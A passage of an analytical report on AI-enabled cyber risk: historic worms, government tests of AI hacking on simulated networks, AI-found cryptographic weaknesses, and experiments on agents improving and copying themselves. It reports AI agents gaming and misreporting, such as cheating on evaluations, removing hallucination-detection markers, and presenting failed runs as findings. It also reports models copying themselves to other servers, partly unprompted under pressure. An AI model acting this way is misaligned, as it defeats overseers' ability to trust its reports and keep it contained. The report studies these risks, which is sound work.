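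The developers of these programs had little control over how far the damage spread after release. Morris misjudged how often his worm should reinfect a computer. Stuxnet's developers set it to delete itself from a USB stick after three infections, but it still spread around the world. It is unclear whether NotPetya's developers wanted it to spread beyond Ukraine, but its victims included companies in Russia, so the developers probably did not intend all of the damage.

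However, malware that spreads abroad does not always do harm there. Stuxnet did little damage to the roughly 40,000 computers it infected outside Iran, because its destructive code acted only on particular industrial equipment. NotPetya had no such restriction. Shared software and business connections determined how far these programs could spread, but the harm they did depended largely on their design.

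These cases only partly support the claim that one state cannot contain such attacks. Attacked countries relied on foreigners to find the worm or fix the software, but most of these foreigners were companies and individuals who acted without any agreement between governments. A country could also have avoided most of WannaCry's damage by making sure that its hospitals and firms installed a patch released two months earlier. International cooperation mattered more for catching the people responsible.

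### Attribution and punishment

| Attack | Public attribution | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | The New York Times named Morris within days | Three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine |
| Stuxnet | The New York Times named the United States and Israel in June 2012, two years after the discovery; neither has admitted it | None for the attack |
| WannaCry | The United States, Britain and allies blamed North Korea in December 2017, after seven months | US charges in 2018 against a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok; no conviction |
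| NotPetya | Britain, the United States and allies blamed the Russian military in February 2018, after eight months | Sanctions, and US charges in 2020 against six officers; no arrests announced |

Morris, the only malware author sentenced, lived in the country where he had done most of the damage. Investigators also had some luck. According to the FBI's *The Morris Worm* (2018), a friend of his phoned The New York Times to say that the worm was a harmless experiment gone wrong, and accidentally revealed his initials in a later conversation.

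The evidence for the other attributions varies in quality. For Stuxnet, it comes mainly from David Sanger's *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, which relied on participants in the programme. Goldsmith (2012), in *Sanger Attributes Stuxnet to United States and Israel*, called the attribution credible but noted that the interviews were anonymous. The only related prosecution in the United States concerned leaks to the press. James Cartwright, a retired general, admitted lying to investigators, and President Obama pardoned him.

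The NotPetya indictment is much more specific and identifies four of the six officers as developers of parts of the program, but no court has tested these accusations. The Department of Justice thanked authorities in Ukraine, South Korea, New Zealand, Georgia and Britain for their help. Several states could therefore cooperate well enough to name suspects, but they could not arrest people whom Russia did not want to hand over.

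### The argument that cyber conflict is restrained

Some scholars think the danger from cyberattacks has been greatly exaggerated. Thomas Rid argued in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (a 2012 article, later a book) that an act of war has to be violent, serve as a means to an end and have a political purpose, and that no cyberattack on record had met all three conditions. He classed the attacks as sabotage, espionage or subversion, and pointed out that they can take the place of violence. Stuxnet, for example, broke centrifuges without a bombing raid.

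In *The dynamics of cyber conflict between rival antagonists, 2001–11* (2014), the political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness found that only 20 of 126 pairs of rival states had engaged in cyber conflict, that the incidents were limited in severity, and that most disputes stayed within one region. They think states hold back because they fear retaliation, harm to bystanders, and having their own weapons reused against them.

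The four cases support much of this. None meets Shevlane and colleagues' definition of extreme harm, which starts at tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The highest estimate for NotPetya is at most a twentieth of the financial threshold, and no death toll from any of the four comes close to tens of thousands. Most victims were working again within days or weeks. These are among the worst attacks of three decades, so ordinary attacks fall even further short.

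But Rid, Valeriano and Maness developed their arguments before the NotPetya attack of 2017. NotPetya does not refute Rid, because very expensive sabotage is still sabotage, but it makes the label "war" less useful for judging how much damage to expect. If the governments that blamed Russia are right, it also weakens Valeriano and Maness's evidence that rival governments show restraint. That evidence comes from disputes between governments, whereas many attackers are criminals who have less reason to fear retaliation. Even when a government plans a limited attack, the program can spread further than intended.

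Recovery also depended partly on luck. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported in 2018 that NotPetya destroyed nearly every copy of the data that controlled access to Maersk's network. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken that office offline before the attack. According to computer experts cited by GAO, a few changes to the Morris worm would have let it erase files or alter them unnoticed for weeks. Such near misses call for some caution, because almost any accident could have been worse if a few details had changed, and bad luck had already made the Morris worm more harmful than its author planned.

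The damage also grew as more of the economy came to depend on computers. The Morris worm infected between 2 and 10 per cent of the internet and cost at most $10 million. WannaCry infected far less than 0.1 per cent of the world's Windows computers and may have cost 400 times as much. Two attacks are too few to establish a trend, but they show that later losses can exceed earlier ones. The sceptics' case therefore describes what had happened by 2017 better than it predicts what will happen next.

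### Fixed programs and agents that adapt

Much of this record applies whether or not an attacker uses AI. Hospitals in different countries still run the same software, companies connect their offices, and other countries still cannot arrest a suspect whose own government offers protection. The record is much less useful for predicting how far an AI agent would spread and how hard it would be to stop, because all four programs followed fixed instructions.

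Stuxnet "did not detect that its environment had changed", as Sanger put it in WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012). Every copy of WannaCry stopped for the same reason, and none could work around it. An agent that can change its approach might survive a single fix. It could also find different flaws on different networks, so shared software would matter less. But an agent might instead recognise that it had left its target and stop, which would reduce the harm to other countries. Attacks before 2018 cannot show which is more likely.

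The older programs were small enough to copy themselves quickly and run on ordinary office computers. Stuxnet was about half a megabyte and WannaCry less than four, whereas a capable AI model takes up many gigabytes and usually needs specialised hardware. An attacker may therefore prefer to run an agent on a few servers and direct it at victims from there. The company that owns those servers, or the state where they are located, could then shut the agent down, whereas the Morris worm had no central machine to switch off. Shutting the agent down would not stop small programs that it had already written and released to spread on their own.

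## Tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems

Testers can directly measure how well an AI agent finds its way through an unfamiliar network by letting it attack systems they have built for the purpose. Past worms are poor evidence of this ability. Most of the detailed public results come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested frontier models since 2023. AISI does not sell models, but it relies on developers for early access to theirs.

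### How testers measure attacking skill

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag tasks. The model receives a small target system with a weakness and has to exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". A program can check the answer, so testers can easily repeat the task many times. AISI grades its tasks from beginner to expert level, and expert tasks typically require more than ten years of experience. But each task covers only a narrow set of skills, and the target is guaranteed to have a weakness.

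A cyber range is a simulated company network in which a model has to link many steps across several machines. One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from the first look around the network to a full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Testers count the steps completed as well as the takeovers, so they can measure how far a model got in a failed attempt.

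Testers can also have a model search real software for unknown flaws. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) notes that Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company announced in April 2026, could find and exploit such flaws on its own. These searches are the closest to real attacks but the hardest to score, because the number of flaws found depends on how much code was searched and how much computing power was used, and nobody knows how many the model missed. The ten thousand serious vulnerabilities from Project Glasswing therefore show that models can find such flaws, but not how often a model would succeed against a given target.

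### How a time horizon is computed

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. This puts different kinds of tasks on one scale. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) explains the method. AISI first gives each task in a set of short, self-contained tests a human completion time. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs a model on all the tasks and calculates how the success rate falls as they get longer.

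METR, a research non-profit that developed the approach, describes this fall with a curve that can be written as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes an expert time *t*, *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *b* is how steeply success falls. For an 80 per cent chance, (*t*/*h*)^*b* has to equal 1/4. If *h* is two hours and *b* is 1, the 80 per cent horizon is 30 minutes. If *b* is 2, it is an hour. Horizons are therefore comparable only at the same success rate. AISI put the 80 per cent horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, at 16 minutes.

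AISI estimates the doubling time by fitting an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that horizons doubled every eight months, a rate that multiplies them by about 2.8 each year. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months, which multiplies them by about 5.9 each year. The earlier trend went back to 2023, while the later estimate covers only the period since late 2024, when models that reason step by step appeared. The drop therefore does not mean that progress almost doubled its speed in three months.

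The shorter doubling time seems fairly robust for the period it covers. It stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out, and METR's separate tests of software engineering give 4.2 months. But only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and few experts have attempted those. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Both models beat the trend, but the test could no longer measure well by how much. The simulated networks are more informative for stronger models.

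### Results from December 2025 to December 2026

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI found that models completed apprentice-level tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10 per cent in early 2024. AISI had also tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task. Four months later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of expert-level attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI noted a similar change in tests by the security company Irregular, where success on the hardest tasks rose from almost zero to about 60 per cent.

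Mythos Preview was also the first model to take over all of The Last Ones. Over ten attempts it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the office part of the network, so its ability to attack industrial systems went largely untested. A later version of the model solved Cooling Tower the following month.

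| Reported | Model | Simulated network | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
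| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to separate some of these scores. A model with a true success rate of 45 per cent would succeed three times or fewer in about a quarter of such tests, and six times or more in about another quarter. The December result is much firmer, because a model with a true success rate of 75 per cent would succeed in all 12 runs only about 3 per cent of the time.

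Zero Energy is also a harder test than The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended network in which the designers planted a route to takeover. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the Zero Energy network has stronger security controls and no planted route, so the models had to find attack paths that AISI had not intended. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the test, while two of the company's later models solved it in every completed run. A moderate improvement in general ability can apparently take a model from always failing to almost always succeeding, perhaps because a long attack fails if any one of its steps does.

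GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). At that price, computing costs would hardly limit how many networks an attacker could try. But AISI had switched off the model's safeguards against misuse, no security team was watching, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. The result shows what the model can do for someone who has removed its safeguards, such as a thief with a copy of its parameters, rather than for an ordinary customer.

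### Unwatched networks and limited budgets

AISI's earlier ranges had no active defenders, few defensive tools and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The attacker also started inside the network. These gaps could greatly affect success rates. For example, if a model took over an unmonitored network 60 per cent of the time, and defenders of a monitored one had a 5 per cent chance of detecting and removing it at each of the 32 steps, it would have a 19 per cent chance of completing every step undetected. Its overall success rate would fall to about 12 per cent. With a 1 per cent chance of detection per step, the success rate would be about 43 per cent. No published result from these ranges shows which figure is closer to the truth.

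Even at the lower figure, hospitals as a group would still be at risk. A criminal who attacked a hundred similar hospitals, with a 12 per cent chance of getting into each, would get into about 12. Getting into one particular well-defended target matters more to a spy who wants something specific than to a criminal who can choose among many targets.

Goals are usually clearer in a test than in a real intrusion. AISI directed Mythos Preview to attack, and AISI's capture-the-flag tasks specify what to retrieve. A real attacker has to work out which files are valuable, whether a machine is a decoy, and when to stop. In Zero Energy, the model had less guidance because it could not assume that an attack route existed.

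Limits on computing power have the opposite effect and make models look weaker than they are. Testers cap the number of tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. AISI allows only 2.5 million per task when it measures time horizons, which keeps results comparable over the years. The Decoder's *UK AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that no model AISI tested could solve The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a lower cap would have made every model seem incapable of it. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million. A well-funded attacker can use more than that, so the scores are closer to a lower limit on what such an attacker could do in an unwatched network.

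In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. If a model finds the answer through a shortcut, its score may overstate its skill at the intended task, and testers have to read the record of each run to check whether this happened. What counts as cheating is less clear in a test range where the designers planted no route to the target, because a real attacker would use any shortcut available.

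### Whether Anthropic exaggerated

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it said the model was so dangerous that it had set up a defensive project worth more than $100 million. Sceptics replied that the company was overselling its product. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reports one of their better arguments, which is that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks, yet no catastrophe followed its release.

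The sceptics were right that Mythos Preview was not unique for long, since GPT-5.5 equalled its first score on The Last Ones within weeks. This weakens the idea that Anthropic had a special lead, but not the claim that the capability was dangerous. The danger is harder to contain if two companies reach the same level almost together. AISI's tests, which Anthropic did not run, also confirmed that Mythos Preview could carry out long attacks on weak networks. In April it was still reasonable to doubt that this would carry over to better-protected networks. The Zero Energy result removes much of that doubt, but not the doubt about networks with alert defenders.

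A few months without a catastrophe after a model's release are limited evidence that its ability to attack computer systems is not dangerous. Attackers need time to adopt new tools, and developers' safeguards may have stopped some attackers.

### Weaknesses in encryption

Most of the flaws in these tests affect one program or one network, but banks, hospitals, phones and governments worldwide rely on the same few encryption methods. Each method depends on a problem that mathematicians believe is too hard to solve without a secret key. If someone finds a much easier way to solve it, every product that uses the method is affected at once.

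In their *Joint statement on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each company, during tests of models it had not released, had independently discovered flaws in some cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These flaws are mathematical and do not come from programming mistakes. The companies told the US government and have restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

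OpenAI and Anthropic have not named the affected algorithms. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) reports that neither the companies nor the US government has disclosed whether the findings break these algorithms or only weaken some of the assumptions behind them. The possible consequences therefore range from a costly upgrade to the exposure of a large share of the world's private data. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. British officials confirmed that the discovery exists and agree with that assessment.

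*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing. Prince advised people to assume that the problem concerns anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two families of methods that secure most web traffic. His advice is about what to replace and does not show that either family is broken.

On 2 December the US National Security Agency had urged operators of sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The two companies say the weaknesses do not affect the US standards for these methods. The agency also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data, hoping to read it later. Switching can protect a country's future messages but not those already copied, so the potential harm is hard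 to reverse even if the first practical attack is years away.

Outsiders can check some of the AI-assisted cryptography that Anthropic has published. In July 2026 its researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures, and to improve attacks on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can run the HAWK attack against a weaker version of the scheme and see within hours that it works, while the AES result is a subtler gain in speed. Even a computer-checked proof of the AES result needs experts to confirm that it proves the right statement. The public cannot check the December findings and has to rely on governments and companies that have seen them.

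Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argued that an AI system that could thoroughly test new cryptographic methods had arrived at the best possible moment, because the world was already replacing its old ones. Methods that survived would deserve more trust. The December announcement partly supports this, since replacements were ready. But Anthropic has also published separate papers on theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms, including ML-KEM, which organisations are switching to. The US National Security Agency has announced no plans to abandon ML-KEM. Otto (2026) sensibly concludes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that organisations should be able to change algorithms quickly instead of trusting any single one.

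Two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that others could too. Both argue that restricting American research would not stop foreign laboratories from making such discoveries. They have an interest in avoiding restrictions, but their own experience supports the argument. Secrecy can give defenders time, though nobody outside the companies knows how much.

### Who gains from faster discovery

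AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a defensive use of these skills, in which the institute's engineers had models look for mistakes in its own cloud systems. Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends largely on what happens after someone finds a flaw.

If AI helps attackers exploit software flaws faster, organisations lose much of the benefit of installing patches moderately quickly. Suppose attackers need ten days after a patch is released to produce an exploit for the flaw it fixes. A hospital that installs the patch after 14 days is exposed for four days, and one that takes 60 days is exposed for 50. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposures rise to 13 and 59 days. The faster hospital's exposure more than triples, while the slower one's grows by less than a fifth. Only organisations that install the patch within a day avoid exposure.

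Defenders have two advantages that this example leaves out. They can search their code before releasing it, when attackers have no access, and each repair removes a flaw permanently. If AI finds flaws faster than programmers create them, software should eventually become safer. There is already evidence of rapid repair. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) previewed a speech in which Richard Horne of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) counted more than a thousand repairs in one month to Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet. This could mean that developers are clearing a backlog or that the backlog is very large. If the number of new flaws fell even as models improved, that would be the sign that defenders are winning.

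The NCSC expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now. Dave Chismon, its technology chief for architecture, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses little if an agent's attempt fails, but an agent that makes a mistake while repairing a hospital's network could shut down a ward. As of September, officials had seen record numbers of repairs but no comparable rise in attacks. By late November, the agency had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, though these exploited no new kinds of weakness (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

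The balance will probably differ between sectors and countries. A browser can update itself overnight, while a hospital may have to test a repair on equipment that it cannot easily switch off. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) attributes old weaknesses in British organisations to years of "tech on the cheap". Countries with less money and fewer specialists are likely to be slower still, even though they receive the same repairs from the same companies. A government can speed up repairs on its own, for instance by paying for newer equipment.

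In July 2026 AISI found that the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would soon release Astra widely, with limits on its strongest cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). If the gap stayed the same, anyone, including attackers, could download a comparable model without those limits in the first half of 2027. A hospital that replaces its old systems once every few years would still be running most of its current systems then.

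## Tests of whether AI agents can improve or copy themselves

Most cyber tests measure an agent as the testers set it up. An attacker can keep improving the agent, or have it improve itself, so it may score much higher a week after the test. Experiments on self-improvement began with agents that edit their own harness, the lowest of the four grades. Researchers now also test how well models do AI research.

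### Agents that edit their own harness

The best-known early experiment is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI introduced in 2025. This coding agent rewrote its own program, but not the language model inside it. It tested each new version on programming problems and kept an archive of versions to build on. Its score on SWE-bench, which tests the ability to repair real software, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. It also did better than a comparison system whose editing component stayed fixed. In a side experiment, one version scored well by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect made-up results.

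*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct experimental link between hacking and self-improvement. The study tested an agent using Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model, on 36 capture-the-flag puzzles from a competition for high-school students. The unmodified agent solved 58 per cent on its first try. With eight hours on an H100, a chip common in AI data centres, and no help from people or a stronger model, the agent raised its success rate to over 81 per cent. The computing cost less than $36.

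In the most effective method, which was also one of the simplest, the model read the record of each failed attempt and wrote itself better instructions for the next one. This worked better than just trying again. However, the comparison with the baseline agent overstates the method's benefit, because the baseline agent had one try and the improved agent had several. If the agent had a 58 per cent chance of solving each puzzle per try, a second identical try alone would raise the total to 82 per cent. Real puzzles differ in difficulty, so retrying helps less than that, but some of the gain must come from the extra tries.

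Wei and colleagues argue that hacking suits self-improvement because success is usually obvious. The agent either gets the hidden text or it doesn't. An attacker with a copy of the program can easily retry, starting afresh each time. A live system may lock an account after a few failures, so the agent has to improve before attacking it. The researchers tried two ways of doing this, using a separate set of 54 practice puzzles. They retrained the model on 33 of its own successful attempts, and they had it redesign its own workflow. Both methods raised its first-try success but took more computing power, and the redesigned workflows varied a lot in quality. Retraining goes a little beyond editing the harness because it changes the model itself.

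The puzzles are easy and the model is weak by 2026 standards, so the size of the gain probably doesn't carry over to current agents. The study still shows that a single-try test can understate what an attacker could do with very little money. It is much weaker evidence about AI research, where an agent often has to run an expensive experiment to find out whether an idea works, and sometimes the result is still unclear.

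### Help for human researchers

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study that randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training an existing model). Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

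Random assignment matters because skilled researchers might otherwise choose the better model, which would make its effect look larger. But everyone in the comparison used AI, so the study measures the advantage of one model over another, not the total benefit of AI help. It also covers only one task, which has an obvious measure of success.

A faster training script shortens later experiments, so this kind of help can speed up further AI development. In the study, though, METR chose what to speed up, and the participants decided which of the model's suggestions to use. An AI system running most of the research cycle would have to make such decisions itself.

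### Choosing which experiments to run

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one of these decisions separately from programming skill. The tested model described experiments in words, and another model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. The eight tasks covered areas such as selecting training data and making a model resist manipulation. Each run had 40 hours of computing on one H100. For comparison, 24 human experts, at least two per task, worked with the same computing budget and programming assistant. The best expert attempt on each task was the standard.

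Each model's score, called a multiplier, measured how much computing it saved compared with an expert. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a result that the model reached in 20, the multiplier was 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 on the seven tasks it agreed to do (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Fable 5.1 averaged about 1.7, but its interval includes 1, so it may be no better than the experts. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, including pay.

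This is strong evidence that the best models can choose experiments well when someone has set the problem. But the multiplier measures speed, and going far beyond the expert's final result does not raise it. The multipliers of the best models have doubled every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months. The gain in speed would also be smaller in a larger project. If experiments take up half of a project's time, running them 2.3 times as fast would shorten the project by only 28 per cent.

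The models also benefited from seeing a reliable score after each experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score in versions of four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, and the comparison with experts is unfair to the models because the experts could see the score. Still, one would expect a large drop if self-improvement depends on good feedback.

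None of the 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify contained a newly invented component. The experts' submissions contained no inventions either. Of the experts' submissions, 20 per cent tuned an existing recipe, 72 per cent combined known methods and 8 per cent modified one. Known methods may have been the better use of 40 hours of computing for both people and models. The study therefore leaves open whether models could supply the new ideas that long-term progress might need.

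The models are worse than the best experts at telling real improvements from chance. The strongest experts measured how much their results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real. An agent that mistakes luck for progress may base its next experiments on a method that doesn't work, and the mistake could last a long time if no person reviews the results.

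In the experiment closest to automated AI research, Opus 4.8 did both the planning and the programming. Its multiplier was 0.80, about the same as the 0.84 with a separate programming assistant. One agent can therefore take a small project from first experiment to final result at roughly expert efficiency, though the uncertainty is large. People still chose the problem, supplied the data and decided what counted as success.

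### Choosing questions and judging results

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, such as planning research and designing graphics, with less guidance. It graded the output by the standards it sets for employees. In October, the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

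One of the failures is especially relevant to AI research. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set the limit on their response length too low, so 22 per cent of the runs ended without an answer. It then wrongly reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

A second round in November included newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor did. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would be a serious problem for a system that had to judge its own successors.

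It is also easy to conclude too much from AI's failures on these tasks. Before the October results, Epoch had removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. A test that drops the tasks AI can do will always show AI failing at the rest, so it can't measure how much of Epoch's work AI could take over. Epoch also studies AI rather than building it. A laboratory could train a better model without being able to design a clear graphic, so the errors in planning and interpreting experiments matter more.

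Other studies have tested whether models can recognise or produce promising research ideas. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, each labelled with the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. The best model agreed with the labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for human researchers. With only 92 pairs, 60 per cent is barely distinguishable from chance.

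In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models read research published up to 2025 and write more than 90,000 proposals, then compared the proposals with research published in 2026. The models matched the field's broad directions but did much worse at matching its concrete approaches. Both studies treat human choices as the right answer, so a good idea that researchers overlooked would count against a model. Even so, they give little reason to think that models skilled at running experiments are equally skilled at choosing what to study.

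### Building a more capable successor

None of these experiments comes close to recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds a better one. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept the same language model throughout. The agents in TasteVal trained models, but those models did not run the next study.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explores part of this loop using models with between 10,000 and 1.2 million parameters, the numbers set during training. Even small models that can hack have billions. Each model in the paper has to produce the code that defines its offspring, the code that trains the offspring and the training data. In the simplest version, the offspring learns only to repeat this process, so success would show that a model can pass on instructions for building itself, but the offspring would be no more capable than its parent.

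The paper also explains why an agent that copies its own files isn't evolving. The copy is exact, so there are no differences for selection to act on. Improvement requires changes between generations and a way of keeping the ones that help.

### Copying to another computer

Early tests split self-replication into separate tasks. RepliBench, which AISI published in 2025, covers obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's parameters, setting the model up on other computers and keeping it there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the benchmark's 20 groups of tasks. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that success in AISI's replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025.

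An agent that can pass separate tasks may still fail to do them all in a row. If it had an independent 60 per cent chance of passing each of four stages, it would complete the sequence only 13 per cent of the time. Pan and colleagues tested the copying stages as one sequence in a 2025 study, where a Qwen model succeeded 70 per cent of the time, but they gave it access to the target computer.

Researchers at Palisade Research added the break-in and tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They counted a run as a success if the copy answered requests. The results below exclude runs in which the agent refused the task.

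| Agent | Model it copied | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 | 33% |

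Only the Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models ran on their developers' servers and had no access to their own parameters, so they installed Qwen instead. The 81 per cent rate shows how well a frontier model can break in and set up another model, an ability that would be useful to a criminal, but it doesn't show that Claude could escape from Anthropic. Counting refusals as failures lowers the rates of some models, with GPT-5.4's falling from 33 to 15 per cent.

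Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs but produced a working copy in only two. Nine months later, Opus 4.6 gained control slightly less consistently but was far better at copying. This suggests that progress came mainly from getting better at managing a long series of ordinary technical steps, a skill that developers also want for legitimate work.

The experimenters supplied much of what an agent outside the test would have to find. They told the agent to replicate, gave it the target's address, built a single easy flaw into the target, and left login details where a successful intruder could get them. The target had no active defences and had the expensive chips needed to run the model. The agent worked out for itself what the flaw was, how to use it, and how to move and start the copy.

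In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B received one instruction on a server in Canada and then copied itself to servers in the United States, Finland and India in turn. Each copy attacked the next server, which had a different flaw. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes, and nobody intervened until the experimenters stopped it. By then, shutting down the Canadian server would have left three working copies in three other countries. But the experimenters had prepared all four machines and set each one up to lead to the next, and no run in the study was fully independent.

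A chain of copies is also far from sustained growth, which would require each copy to produce more than one other, on average, before someone shuts it down. The larger Qwen model succeeded in only 6 per cent of attempts at the third step of a chain. At that rate, each copy would need about 17 suitable targets to replace itself; at 33 per cent, it would need three. Few servers on the internet have the right chips, and the paper identifies the likely main obstacle as finding ones that are also vulnerable, a step the tests skipped. If an agent found enough targets, it might have plenty of time to attack them, because making a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes, while companies typically take ten days to notice an intruder.

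These success rates also don't measure whether an agent would try to replicate without instructions. AISI reported no spontaneous attempts in its tests. In another 2025 study, by Zhang and colleagues, more than half of the models tried to copy themselves when they were under pressure to keep a service running and had access to a group of computers. A model may therefore copy itself to achieve another goal, at least when copying is easy and useful. The model's own tendencies matter less for deliberate misuse, since the person running an open-weight model can train it not to refuse.

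### Cheap devices

The shortage of suitable targets would matter much less if a model could run on household devices. KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* reports that Anthropic said in October 2026 that small models might be months away from being able to replicate on products such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes. In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers ran a small model across 15 Android TV boxes.

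The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that critics objected that the experiments were simplified and that the model in control ran elsewhere. The second objection is more serious. If the devices depend on a model on someone's server, shutting down that server stops the attack, and the devices are more like remote-controlled tools than independent copies. This doesn't refute Anthropic's claim, which was about what small models may soon be able to do, but it does mean that the experiments don't demonstrate replication.

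In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) considers the threat less new than it seems. Ordinary malware has spread through household devices for years, and in 2016 a program called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers without any AI. An AI agent could also find a new way in after owners had closed the old one. But a model small enough to run on a television box is likely to be worse at this than one that needs a data-centre chip, and if a single copy has to be spread across 15 boxes, the agent must break into all 15.

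## Attacks and accidents involving AI agents outside the laboratory

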